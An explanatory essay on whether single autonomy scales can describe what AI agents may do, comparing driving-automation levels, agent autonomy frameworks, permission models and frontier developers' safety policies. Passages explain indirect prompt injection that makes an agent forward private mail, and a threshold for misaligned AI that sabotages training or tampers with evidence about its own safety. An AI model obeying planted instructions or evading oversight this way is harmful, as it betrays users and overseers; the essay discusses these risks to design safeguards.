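# Whether linear autonomy scales can describe what an AI agent is allowed to do

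## What is the difference between an agent's autonomy, its abilities and its permissions?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, whereas a chatbot without tools only produces text for a person to use. Given a goal, an agent works out a series of steps and carries them out in other software. For example, it may search a company's database, fill in a spreadsheet and email the result to a customer. Developers, regulators and researchers often grade agents on a single scale, commonly one of autonomy, which runs from systems that act only on command to systems that work unattended. The organisation that deploys an agent must separately decide which mailboxes, files and accounts it may touch. How skilled the agent is differs from both its grade and its permissions.

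### Agents and tools

There is no generally accepted definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds that leading companies still define the term differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition covers "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that follows a fixed script could meet the first definition but not the second. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue goals for a user.

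A tool is a function that the agent can call to fetch information or change something outside itself. The model only writes text. To send an email, it writes a tool call containing the tool's name and arguments, such as the recipient and the message. The software around the model runs the call and returns the result as more text. Every action therefore passes through ordinary software, which can block it.

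The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to what it can do, because some tools allow a much wider range of actions than others. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a "computer use agent", whose main tool is access to a computer and a browser. According to the framework, such an agent can take any action that a person could take with the same equipment.

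### Capability and permission

A permission is a right to perform one kind of action on one kind of resource, possibly under conditions. The idea is much older than AI agents. *Assessment of Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2006), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a permission as a combination of an object and an operation. Changing either one makes a different permission. In one of the report's examples, a bank teller and an accountant can both debit and credit, but they hold different permissions because the teller may do so only on customers' records and the accountant only on the general ledger. Conditions can narrow a permission further. In another example, a bank lets an employee act as a teller only during set banking hours.

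For example, a hypothetical AI agent works as an office assistant, handling a company's correspondence and bills. It may hold up to four permissions.

| Permission | Action | Resource | A condition the company might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Read private mail | Read | An employee's mailbox | Only messages from the last 30 days |
| (b) Send mail outside the company | Send | Outside addresses | Only to known customers |
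| (c) Create a payment | Create | The payment system | Only below a fixed sum |
| (d) Approve a payment | Approve | Payments awaiting approval | Only during office hours |

An agent's permission set is all the permissions it holds at one time. The company can grant any combination of the four permissions, with or without the conditions.

Capability is what a model or agent is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) compare agents with human staff. An employee may be fully able to do a task alone but still need approval first, or may have authority only within a limited scope. They apply the distinction to a data engineering agent in corporate use. Its assessed capability was high, but their framework set a lower level of allowed autonomy because of the risk, the difficulty of reversing its actions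 and the organisation's readiness.

An agent can also have a permission that it lacks the ability to use well. A company can grant permission (d) to an assistant that cannot tell a forged invoice from a genuine one. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in the running of IT systems, gives examples of both mismatches. An investigating agent with read-only access becomes more capable when it starts to choose its own diagnostic queries, but it gains no right to change anything. A simple controller may have no general ability to diagnose faults and still be allowed to carry out one recovery action that people approved in advance.

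Permissions can also change while an agent's abilities stay the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a hypothetical trading agent that a firm has evaluated under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. When a severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, the firm may lower the agent's trading limits, require a person to approve each order or restrict the agent to making recommendations, even though its model, strategy and tools have not changed.

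### Autonomy and agency

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and several later frameworks take up this account. The user is whoever issued the request, and may be a person or another AI agent. On this view, developers choose an agent's autonomy, which does not simply grow with the model's capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

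Feng and colleagues treat agency and autonomy as distinct levers for governing agents. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention for an action and carry it out, and say it depends heavily on tools. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, since it cannot even browse the web, but high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background and processes large volumes of calculations without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps returning to its user for feedback before it continues has higher agency and lower autonomy.

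Agency in this sense is close to a permission set, but coarser. Two assistants may have the same mail tool, while one holds only permission (a) and the other holds both (a) and (b). IMDA captures this difference with the term "action-space", which covers the tools an agent is allowed to use and its permissions on them, with read and write permissions kept separate. IMDA distinguishes this from autonomy, which it says depends on the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement. It also calls action-space "capabilities", a word Zheng and colleagues reserve for technical ability.

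OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for AI applications, makes a similar distinction. It attributes damaging actions by these applications to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. An organisation can reduce any one of these without changing the others.

Two versions of the office assistant can have the same level of autonomy but very different permissions. Assistant 1 holds only permission (a), so it can do no more than read, sort and label incoming mail. Assistant 2 holds all four permissions, so it can also write to strangers and move the company's money. Both run all night, and the user can do nothing except read the activity log or switch them off. This puts both at level 5, the highest of the five levels that Feng and colleagues define by the user's role.

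Assistant 3 has the same four permissions as Assistant 2, so the mail server and the payment system accept the same requests from both. They differ only in how they work with the user. Assistant 3's developers built it to plan and divide the work with the user and report on its progress, and the user can take over at any moment, which puts it at level 2. Ranking the three assistants by autonomy level would place the mail sorter above an assistant that can pay bills.

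Autonomy, abilities and permissions are not fully separate. Suppose the company adds a rule that the assistant may send outside mail only after its user has agreed to the message. This rule is an approval condition, meaning that a person must agree before the agent carries out a given action. It narrows permission (b) and also lowers the assistant's autonomy by involving the user more. A new ability can affect autonomy too. Feng and colleagues note that a new tool for manipulating a database gives an agent more occasions to seek approval, and so may change how it behaves towards its user even if nobody meant to alter its autonomy.

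OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes two settings, a "sandbox mode" and an "approval policy". The sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. If a developer combines a read-only sandbox with a policy of never asking, Codex can only read files and never interrupts the developer. If the developer changes only the policy, so that Codex can ask for approval, it can also edit files, run commands and use the network when the developer agrees. An agent that consults its user more often is therefore not necessarily more restricted.

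### Two dangerous pairs

Permissions matter most when something goes wrong, and with agents one common cause is prompt injection. This is an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an incoming mail, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. It is possible because the system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from outside text. (The Frontier Model Forum calls this form "indirect", and uses "direct" for the case where a user types the malicious instructions in.)

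Two pairs of the office assistant's permissions are dangerous in combination. With (a) and (b), an outsider who plants instructions in an email could get the assistant to forward the company's private correspondence. With (c) and (d), a mistaken or manipulated assistant could both create a false payment and approve it, with no second party to notice.

The payment pair can cause harm without an attacker, and businesses knew this long before they had AI agents. Hu and colleagues describe separation of duties, the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system. In their example, whoever authorizes a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it.

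The same injected instruction can have very different effects on different agents. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an attack that causes limited harm in a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow permissions could lead to stolen data or unauthorized changes in an agent with broad access to files and stored passwords. A hidden instruction to forward the mailbox would fail against Assistant 1, which is not permitted to send mail, but may well succeed against Assistant 2, although both work at level 5.

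Users already struggle to judge what an agent will do. Lassiter and Bent report a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants hesitated to issue prompts because they did not know how extensively the agent might act. Publishing an agent's autonomy level would give users only some of this information. A user who knows that an assistant works at level 5 knows that it will act without asking anyone first, but not whether it can make a payment.

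This follows for a scale that measures only the user's involvement, but other scales measure more. Zheng and colleagues grade "allowed autonomy" partly by the scope of the work, from a single local task to a whole organisation. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* grades a system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. These grades therefore include some information about permissions. It is still unclear whether a better scale could include all of that information, or whether the problem is using a scale at all.

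## What do autonomy scales measure, and why are they used?

Most autonomy scales grade how a person and a machine divide a job. Engineers used such scales for remote-controlled machines and cars long before language-model agents existed, and they also raised most of the objections that now apply to agents. The scales have lasted because people who work with a machine need to know what they must do, and they cannot learn this from a list of the machine's permissions.

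### Undersea vehicles and cars

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance and set out ten levels of automation that researchers still cite. At the lowest level, a person makes every decision and carries it out. At successively higher levels, the computer offers options, recommends one, acts if the person approves, and acts first and reports afterwards. At the tenth level, the computer decides and acts without involving the person. Each level describes who does what in a single decision, so the same machine can move between levels from one decision to the next.

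The best-known levels today are for cars. SAE International, an engineering association that writes technical standards, first published them in 2014. They apply to driving features, such as automatic parking or motorway driving, and one car may have features at different levels. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels.

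| Level | What the feature does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and supervise |
| 3 | Does all the driving, under set conditions | Be ready to take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving and copes with its own failures, under set conditions | Nothing while the feature is on |
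| 5 | The same as level 4, wherever a skilled human driver could manage | Nothing |

Someone in the driver's seat needs to know whether to keep watching the road, and can learn this from a single digit but not from even a detailed specification of suitable roads and speeds. SAE International gives four purposes for its levels: to clarify the driver's role, to establish which features a law or regulation covers, to provide a framework for technical requirements, and to save time in communication. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), which marks the standard's tenth anniversary, credits the standard with giving the field a common terminology at the start. That assessment is not independent, because SAE published it, but the wide use of the numbers supports it.

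Users of AI agents have the same need. Suppose the office assistant stops to ask for approval of a bill, but its user believes that it pays bills without asking. The bill goes unpaid. If the user instead wrongly believes that the assistant will ask first, it may pay a bill that the user meant to check. In both cases the permissions can be right even though the user misunderstands their own job.

There is also experimental evidence that the division of work between person and system affects the person. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, participants did a control task with varying amounts of automation. When the system selected among the options, participants had a lower workload and understood the situation better, but overall performance improved only slightly. When person and system generated the options together, performance was significantly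 worse than when either did so alone. Designers therefore have good reason to choose a level deliberately, but they cannot assume that an intermediate level will produce intermediate results.

Such findings may not carry over well to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with the researcher Kaber, agree that existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They also want research to focus less on constrained, artificial situations and more on the problems of people who design real operating environments.

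### Are the driving levels ranks?

SAE International interprets its level numbers more cautiously than many people who borrow them. According to the 2021 text, the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name categories and do not rank features by merit or technical sophistication. For example, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, but a level 3 feature for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more advanced technology.

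From level 0 to level 4, the feature takes over more and more of the driver's duties. Features at levels 4 and 5 do the same job and differ only in where and when they can do it. SAE International calls the conditions a feature is built for, such as road type, weather, lighting and speed, its operational design domain. SAE acknowledges in the standard that a feature's role and its domain are separate axes, which the taxonomy "collapses" into one set of levels for simplicity. A parking feature and a motorway feature can both be at level 4, for example, even though they work in very different conditions. A manufacturer must therefore give both the level and the domain to describe a feature at levels 1 to 4 accurately.

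Like the limits on a driving feature, an AI agent's permission set accompanies its autonomy level and defines where the agent can act and under what conditions. The resemblance is loose, because limits on a driving feature mostly reflect what the technology can handle, whereas a company may withhold a permission from an agent that could use it well.

The standard also leaves it to the manufacturer to assign a level. SAE International holds that no set of tests can conclusively establish the level, because it describes how the manufacturer intends the feature and its user to share the work, whether or not they do so in practice. A prototype of a level 4 feature is at level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, and a user of a level 3 feature who falls asleep at the wheel still has the duty to take over.

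### Objections to a single level

Sheridan helped to revise the ten levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which distinguishes four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. The office assistant, for example, might collect and sort mail entirely by itself, suggest replies, and leave the sending to its user. It would have a high level for acquiring information and a low one for carrying out actions, and a single level for the whole assistant would hide this difference. Sheridan remarked in the same year that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

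Another objection is that working without people does not by itself make a machine highly autonomous. A working group sponsored by NIST, the US standards institute, spent years developing a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), and published its results up to December 2007. One of its examples is a washing machine, which needs no human help during a wash cycle but does not have a high level of autonomy as a result. The group therefore described unmanned systems on three axes: the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment, and independence from human operators. Only the last corresponds to an autonomy level in the usual sense. The group also renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability". It said the three scores could be combined in a weighted average, but thought the resulting index would probably be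 over-simplified.

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board advised the US Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy altogether. Its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of such levels and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". A mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and designers may leave some to the computer while people control others, so a system can be at several levels at once. The task force thought Sheridan's levels were a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, and that developers had misread them to mean that a vehicle works at one level throughout and that each level is a step towards the next.

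According to the Defense Science Board, this misreading caused practical problems. Programmes built the computer functions needed to take a vehicle to the next level without considering which combination of human and machine abilities would best achieve the mission. The resulting designs were brittle, needed extra staff and adapted poorly to new missions. As a replacement, the task force proposed that designers examine a system from three views: which users it supports, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander; how the division of work changes between phases of a mission; and what the design sacrifices for each gain. Designers would record who performs each function and when, rather than give the system an overall grade.

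The board was concerned with designing and buying equipment. It wanted the armed forces to make more use of autonomy, and thought that talk of levels was feeding fears of uncontrolled machines. SAE International uses levels to explain to drivers and lawmakers who is responsible for what, and the board's findings do not show that levels fail at this. Still, the point that a system can be at several levels at once applies to agents. An assistant that writes letters jointly with its user and pays recurring bills without telling anyone would be at a low level for the letters and at the highest for the bills.

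### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues describe five versions of one research assistant, each with a different role for the user, to show that developers can choose an agent's level freely. All five have the same model and the same four tools, for navigating user interfaces, browsing the web, running code and writing documents. Each works on a computer it shares with the user and receives the same request for help finding out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

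At level 1 the user is an operator who plans the work and does much of it. The assistant suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises reports on request, and offers code completions when the user works on a dataset. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The assistant drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they split the work. In the example, the user delegates the reading but handles the hypotheses and the data analysis. Both can contribute to a shared document, and the user can take over the assistant's part at any time.

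At level 3, the user is a consultant. The assistant plans and carries out the research, and asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot directly take over. At level 4, the user is only an approver. The assistant shows its plan without inviting comments, and asks the user for help when it meets an obstacle, such as a login page, or for consent to do something consequential. It chooses a format for the final report and asks the user to approve it, whereas at level 3 it might have asked what the user wanted from the report.

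At level 5 the user is an observer, and the assistant writes the whole report and finds its own way round any obstacle.

Feng and colleagues also suggest when each level makes sense. Level 1 suits expert work with high stakes, and level 2 suits people who want to keep practising a skill. They recommend level 4 for tasks with many small decisions, where an occasional error does little harm. Level 5 may be justifiable in a closed environment such as a simulation, or where the material is so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse. This is a reasonable use of a short scale, because it can help a developer choose between consultation and approval, which a list of tools would not.

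The example shows that autonomy can change while the tools stay the same. Permissions, however, can differ between levels. When the level 4 assistant reaches a login page, the user may supply a password, which lets the assistant read a database it could not read before. The level 5 assistant cannot receive a password during its work, so it must manage without one. The most autonomous version may therefore end up with access to fewer sources than the version below it. Feng and colleagues mention the security risk of storing users' credentials at level 4, but an agent's level does not show which credentials it has received.

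Level 4 also covers very different arrangements. Before work starts, the user can specify which actions require approval. One user might require it for every payment and another only for logins, and both assistants would be at level 4. Anyone who wants to know what either assistant can do unattended needs the list of actions as well as the level. Feng and colleagues worry about another problem, "rubber stamping", in which a disengaged user approves whatever appears. Like the sleeping driver of a level 3 car, this user still has a role in the design but isn't performing it.

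### Measuring the level

If developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, outsiders need a way to check it. This matters to Feng and colleagues partly because they propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. They say reading the code would take few resources but would not capture how the agent and user interact. They also reject ordinary capability benchmarks as a test of autonomy, because an agent's level can change while its capabilities stay the same.

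Their alternative, an "assisted evaluation", measures the least help an agent needs to succeed. The evaluator first chooses a set of tasks and a pass mark, such as a minimum accuracy, and then follows three steps.

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help from a user. If it reaches the pass mark on all the main tasks, it is at level 5.
2. If it fails, it tries again with a user on standby, who at first only approves or rejects actions, as at level 4. The user becomes more involved in each further round, moving to consultation and so on, until the agent passes. The user may be a person or another AI agent, and keeps a log of every intervention.
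3. The evaluator compares the log from the successful round with the descriptions of the five levels and assigns the one that fits.

An agent at level 1 would need five rounds, so an evaluator can save effort by starting at the level where they expect the agent to be. If the agent passes, the evaluator repeats the test with less help, and if it fails, with more.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how developers design an agent to work with its user, but the evaluation measures how much help the agent needs, so an agent's level may not match its design. For example, the company's developers built Assistant 3 to plan and share its work with the user. If it carries on when nobody answers its questions, and the company gives it a better model, it might pass the first round alone and receive level 5, although its developers have not changed how it works with people. Assistant 1, by contrast,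 runs unattended by design, but with a weak model it might sort mail too badly to pass the first round. It could not pass the later rounds either, because it has no means of accepting help. A stricter pass mark can also lower an agent's level.

Feng and colleagues offer the procedure as a sketch, but a developer could still use it to learn how much supervision an agent needs for a given task. As a test of design intent, it has the same problem that led SAE International to treat levels as assigned rather than measured.

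### A scale of what is allowed

The levels discussed so far describe roles, but Zheng and colleagues define their Allowed Autonomy Levels, A1 to A5, by what an organisation authorises an agent to do. They criticise Feng and colleagues for providing no procedure to assess an agent's inherent capabilities or the consequences of giving it a certain level. Their framework pairs each allowed level with a capability level, C1 to C5, that an agent must reach before it can qualify.

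| Allowed level | The person's part | Scope of the work | Capability it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Calls the agent for each task | One local task | C1: perception or simple reasoning |
| A2, "instructions on" | Asks for advice and carries out all actions | Support for decisions | C2: reasoning good enough to advise |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | A workflow | C3: planning and using tools on tasks that people define |
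| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and constraints | A system | C4: planning open-ended work from a goal |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policies | An organisation | C5: running an entire operation, with monitoring and adaptation |

Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest level they can consider allowing. They then ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, given the possible impact, whether the agent's actions are reversible, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. ExxonMobil uses its existing risk questionnaires for this. If the risk is too high, the reviewers consider a lower level. The process stops at A1, and an application that is still too risky at that level needs to be redesigned before deployment. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to fall between A1 and A3.

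Their main example is the data engineering agent, which looks after data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent splits a request such as "find and fix data gaps" among four specialised agents. One might find a gap and another might search the logs for its cause, and the system can then start a job to fill in the missing data. Each specialised agent reaches only C3 by itself, but the reviewers rated the combination C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates the work. They argue that capability should always be assessed for the whole system.

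C4 would permit A4, but ExxonMobil runs the system at A3. A careless repair could corrupt other data, introduce errors that nobody notices or waste computing power, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions. Zheng and colleagues say A3 is justified because people can check the output against reliable data and reverse the repairs. The risk of unnoticed errors slightly weakens this justification, since nobody can reverse an error before noticing it. The company could also run the system at A2, where it would only recommend repairs, and could move between the two levels without reassessing the system's capability.

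A second system answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, drawing on roughly 20,000 field reports a year. It has capability C3 but operates at A2, as an adviser. Nobody can independently verify many of its answers, and wrongly sized equipment is hard to fix once it is in a well.

Both cases support keeping capability and authority separate, and they show how much of the control lies outside the autonomy level. The data agent passes the requesting user's identity through the supervising agent to each tool, has limits on repeated steps, and keeps records that nobody can alter. Passing on the user's identity controls permissions by letting each tool check that user's access rights, which the label A3 does not include.

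### Why keep the scale short?

Zheng and colleagues give rigour, stability and usability as the reasons for their design. Rigour here means criteria clear enough for different reviewers to reach the same conclusion about similar systems. Stability means that levels should describe observable behaviour and decision-making authority, because a level tied to particular models or benchmarks would soon be out of date. Usability is the most important reason for the choice between a scale and a list of permissions. Lawyers, risk managers and governance staff take part in the reviews alongside engineers. They argue that if a framework is too complicated, people will apply it inconsistently or ignore it.

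Anyone who proposes to replace levels with full permission lists has to answer this argument. A committee can discuss whether an agent should be at A2 or A3 and remember what it decided. Few committees would read several hundred access rules with the same care, and rules that nobody reads don't protect anyone. The argument also comes from people with experience of such reviews, since ExxonMobil had been running the wider review process, with its questionnaires and trained advisers, for two years.

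There is less evidence for the new levels themselves. Zheng and colleagues say that five levels have proved practical and that names such as "eyes on" have helped communication, but they report no test of whether reviewers agree with one another. They leave the study of how judgements vary across applications to future work. The framework therefore aims to be rigorous but has not yet been shown to be, and the evidence that it is usable comes from the company's own account.

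### When the columns disagree

A short scale of permission works best if the things it combines change together. Zheng and colleagues assume that as the allowed level rises, people exercise less direct control, the scope of the work widens, actions become harder to reverse, and responsibility moves from whoever runs a task to whoever set the policy. This may well hold for many systems in a large company, but exceptions are easy to construct.

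Suppose the office assistant holds only permission (b), limited to known customers. Every night the accounting software gives it a list of overdue bills, and it writes and sends each customer a reminder. Nobody reads the messages before they are sent, and they can't be recalled. The assistant belongs at A1 by scope, because it does a single local task. The human role fits A4 or A5, because people set the rules in advance and take no part in the run. The assistant also takes irreversible actions without approval, which points to A4 or above.

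The capability requirement adds to the problem, because an agent that completes a task defined by people, using one tool, is at C3 at most and so cannot be allowed a level above A3. But at A3, each action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it or some other mechanism to limit the harm, and this assistant has none of these. For the assistant to send reminders unattended, the company would need A4, which requires an agent that can plan open-ended work, even though the task involves no such planning. Zheng and colleagues do say that a less capable system may receive "greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope", which describes the reminder assistant well, but their table of capability levels does not allow for such a case. The simple controller mentioned earlier, which may carry out one recovery action that people approved in advance, would have the same problem.

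The company could hold each reminder for an hour so that someone can cancel it. This would be a sensible safeguard and might satisfy the conditions for A3 by changing the permission to send mail. The label "eyes on" would still be misleading if everyone had gone home.

Mismatches also occur within the published definitions. An agent at A3 may take an irreversible action if a person approves it, or act without approval if someone can undo the result, so a reader who knows only the agent's level cannot tell which applies. Read literally, the definitions also allow an agent to do less at A2 than at A1. An agent at A2 only gives advice, whereas an agent at A1 carries out a small task when a person calls it, which could include sending a message.

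Reviewers could settle such cases by giving an agent the highest level it reaches in any column. The reminder assistant would then be at A4 or A5, alongside an agent that manages all the company's payments. A company that banned everything above A3 would have to ban the reminder assistant, and one that accepted A5 because the reminders seemed harmless would also be allowing the payments agent.

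## What do AI developers' risk levels say about permissions?

Zheng and colleagues' levels are for an organisation that puts an agent to work. The companies that build the underlying models use levels earlier, to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block help with biological weapons or tighter security against theft of the model. They have to decide this before they know which mailboxes and bank accounts their customers will connect to it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' published policies for such decisions. One element these policies share is the capability threshold, a point at which a particular ability would pose a severe risk and call for new safeguards.

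Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all sort dangers into separate categories and do not place each model on one overall scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has been at version 3.4 since 8 July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* at version 3.1 since 17 April 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* at version 2 since 15 April 2025.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
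|---|---|---|---|
| What the company grades | A model's abilities | A model's abilities | A model's abilities and, for one threshold, how organisations use it |
| Separate categories | Three, with two thresholds each | Several risk domains | Four, with one threshold each |
| What crossing a threshold triggers | Safeguards before release and, at the upper threshold, during development too | Safeguards planned in advance | Safeguards that Anthropic plans, and a recommended argument that the risk is contained |
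| Role of the agent's permissions | Not part of the grade | Not part of the grade | Access to sensitive assets counts towards one threshold |

### Grading abilities

OpenAI tracks a model's abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the improvement of AI itself. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create unprecedented ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a model at High must have safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at Critical must also have them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

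The safeguards that a High grade triggers depend on the category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reading of the new version, found that a High grade triggers security controls in all three categories. In biology and cybersecurity, it also triggers safeguards against misuse when OpenAI releases the model to outsiders. In cybersecurity, it probably also triggers safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) when OpenAI deploys the model internally at large scale. The kind of deployment affects which safeguards OpenAI must apply, but not the grade itself.

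OpenAI's risk levels also aren't an autonomy scale, because OpenAI lists "Long-range Autonomy" only among the areas for which it is still developing threat models and evaluations.

A developer may have to act on a threshold before it knows whether a model has crossed it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results. In February, Anthropic had said that confidently ruling out one of its research thresholds was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Because these announcements concern a model's capabilities, a customer who wants to know whether an agent built on Astra can reach the network must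 check the agent's own settings, such as the sandbox mode in Codex.

Google DeepMind's framework centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*, the company tests for these levels throughout a model's life, prepares safeguards in advance, and involves outside parties where required or appropriate. It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a level and decides explicitly whether a risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025), so a level is one input to a wider assessment.

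The levels belong to separate risk domains, which change between versions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025), version 3.0 added a level for harmful manipulation, the risk that a model changes people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Version 3.1 added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains and merged the domains of misalignment and machine-learning research. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

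If the office assistant ran on a highly persuasive model, the model's manipulation grade would be the same in Assistant 1 and Assistant 2, even though only Assistant 2 can write to people outside the company.

It makes sense for developers to grade models by their abilities, because they cannot foresee which tools customers will connect, and a thief who stole the model could connect it to anything. A grade that assumed limited permissions would be wrong as soon as someone lifted the limits. The model's abilities are therefore the safer basis for decisions about filters or protection against theft. But the grade gives little help to a customer who is deciding what an assistant may access.

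### From safety levels to separate thresholds

Anthropic once had something closer to a single scale. Its first policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of capability with the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

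Anthropic then moved away from this design in stages. An ASL could at first refer to either a model or its safeguards, but in October 2024 the company restricted the term to safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped the commitment to define the tests for each further level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, no longer prescribed a list of controls for future levels, an approach Anthropic had found "overly rigid". The company still uses the label ASL-3 for protections already in place.

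A single level would cause trouble because one model might become dangerous in biology long before it could replace a research team, while another might do the reverse. If both had the same level, at least one would have safeguards that did not fit it. Anthropic objected to grouping different abilities under one level, and its objection did not concern permissions.

The change also had drawbacks. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The old policy listed controls, while the new one calls for a strong argument from developers that the risk is contained. Anthropic admits that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Outsiders can check whether a company has met a numbered level with a list of controls more easily than they can judge such an argument.

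Version 3.4 has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. There may be only a few hundred of these specialists worldwide.

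Another Anthropic threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. They also cross it if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is a plausible cause, and further acceleration looks likely. In Anthropic's example of doubling, if developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, the effective scale of their models grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. At double the pace, a year brings two years of growth, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

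In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this second test is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows. The same model could therefore cross the threshold or not depending on how fast the rest of the field is moving, so inspecting the model and its permissions is not enough to tell whether it has crossed.

### A threshold that counts access

Anthropic's remaining threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, does depend partly on what an AI system can access. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously and by subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold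 to apply first to systems used widely inside AI companies, because these systems could influence the training of their successors and tamper with evidence about their own safety.

This threshold depends on use as well as ability, which is why Anthropic heads the list "capability or usage threshold". The same model could be above it in a laboratory that lets it edit training code and below it in a company that uses it to sort mail. The recommended safeguards include limits on permissions, such as dividing internal systems into compartments, restricting what models can do and reviewing their code. Code review is a form of separation of duties if the reviewer is not the agent that wrote the code.

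The threshold still treats access as an amount. Suppose one research agent can read every file in a laboratory but change nothing, while another can change only the training data and the logs of those changes. The first has more access by most measures, but the second is better placed to sabotage a model and hide the evidence. A reviewer could notice this under Anthropic's definition, which also covers whether sabotage is plausible, but would need the list of permissions to judge that.

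Restrictions also work better if agents do not try to get round them. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, would require the company's models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The draft does not grade agents, so a company that adopted it would still have to write down which files and accounts each agent may use.

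### Does one approval make an agent safer?

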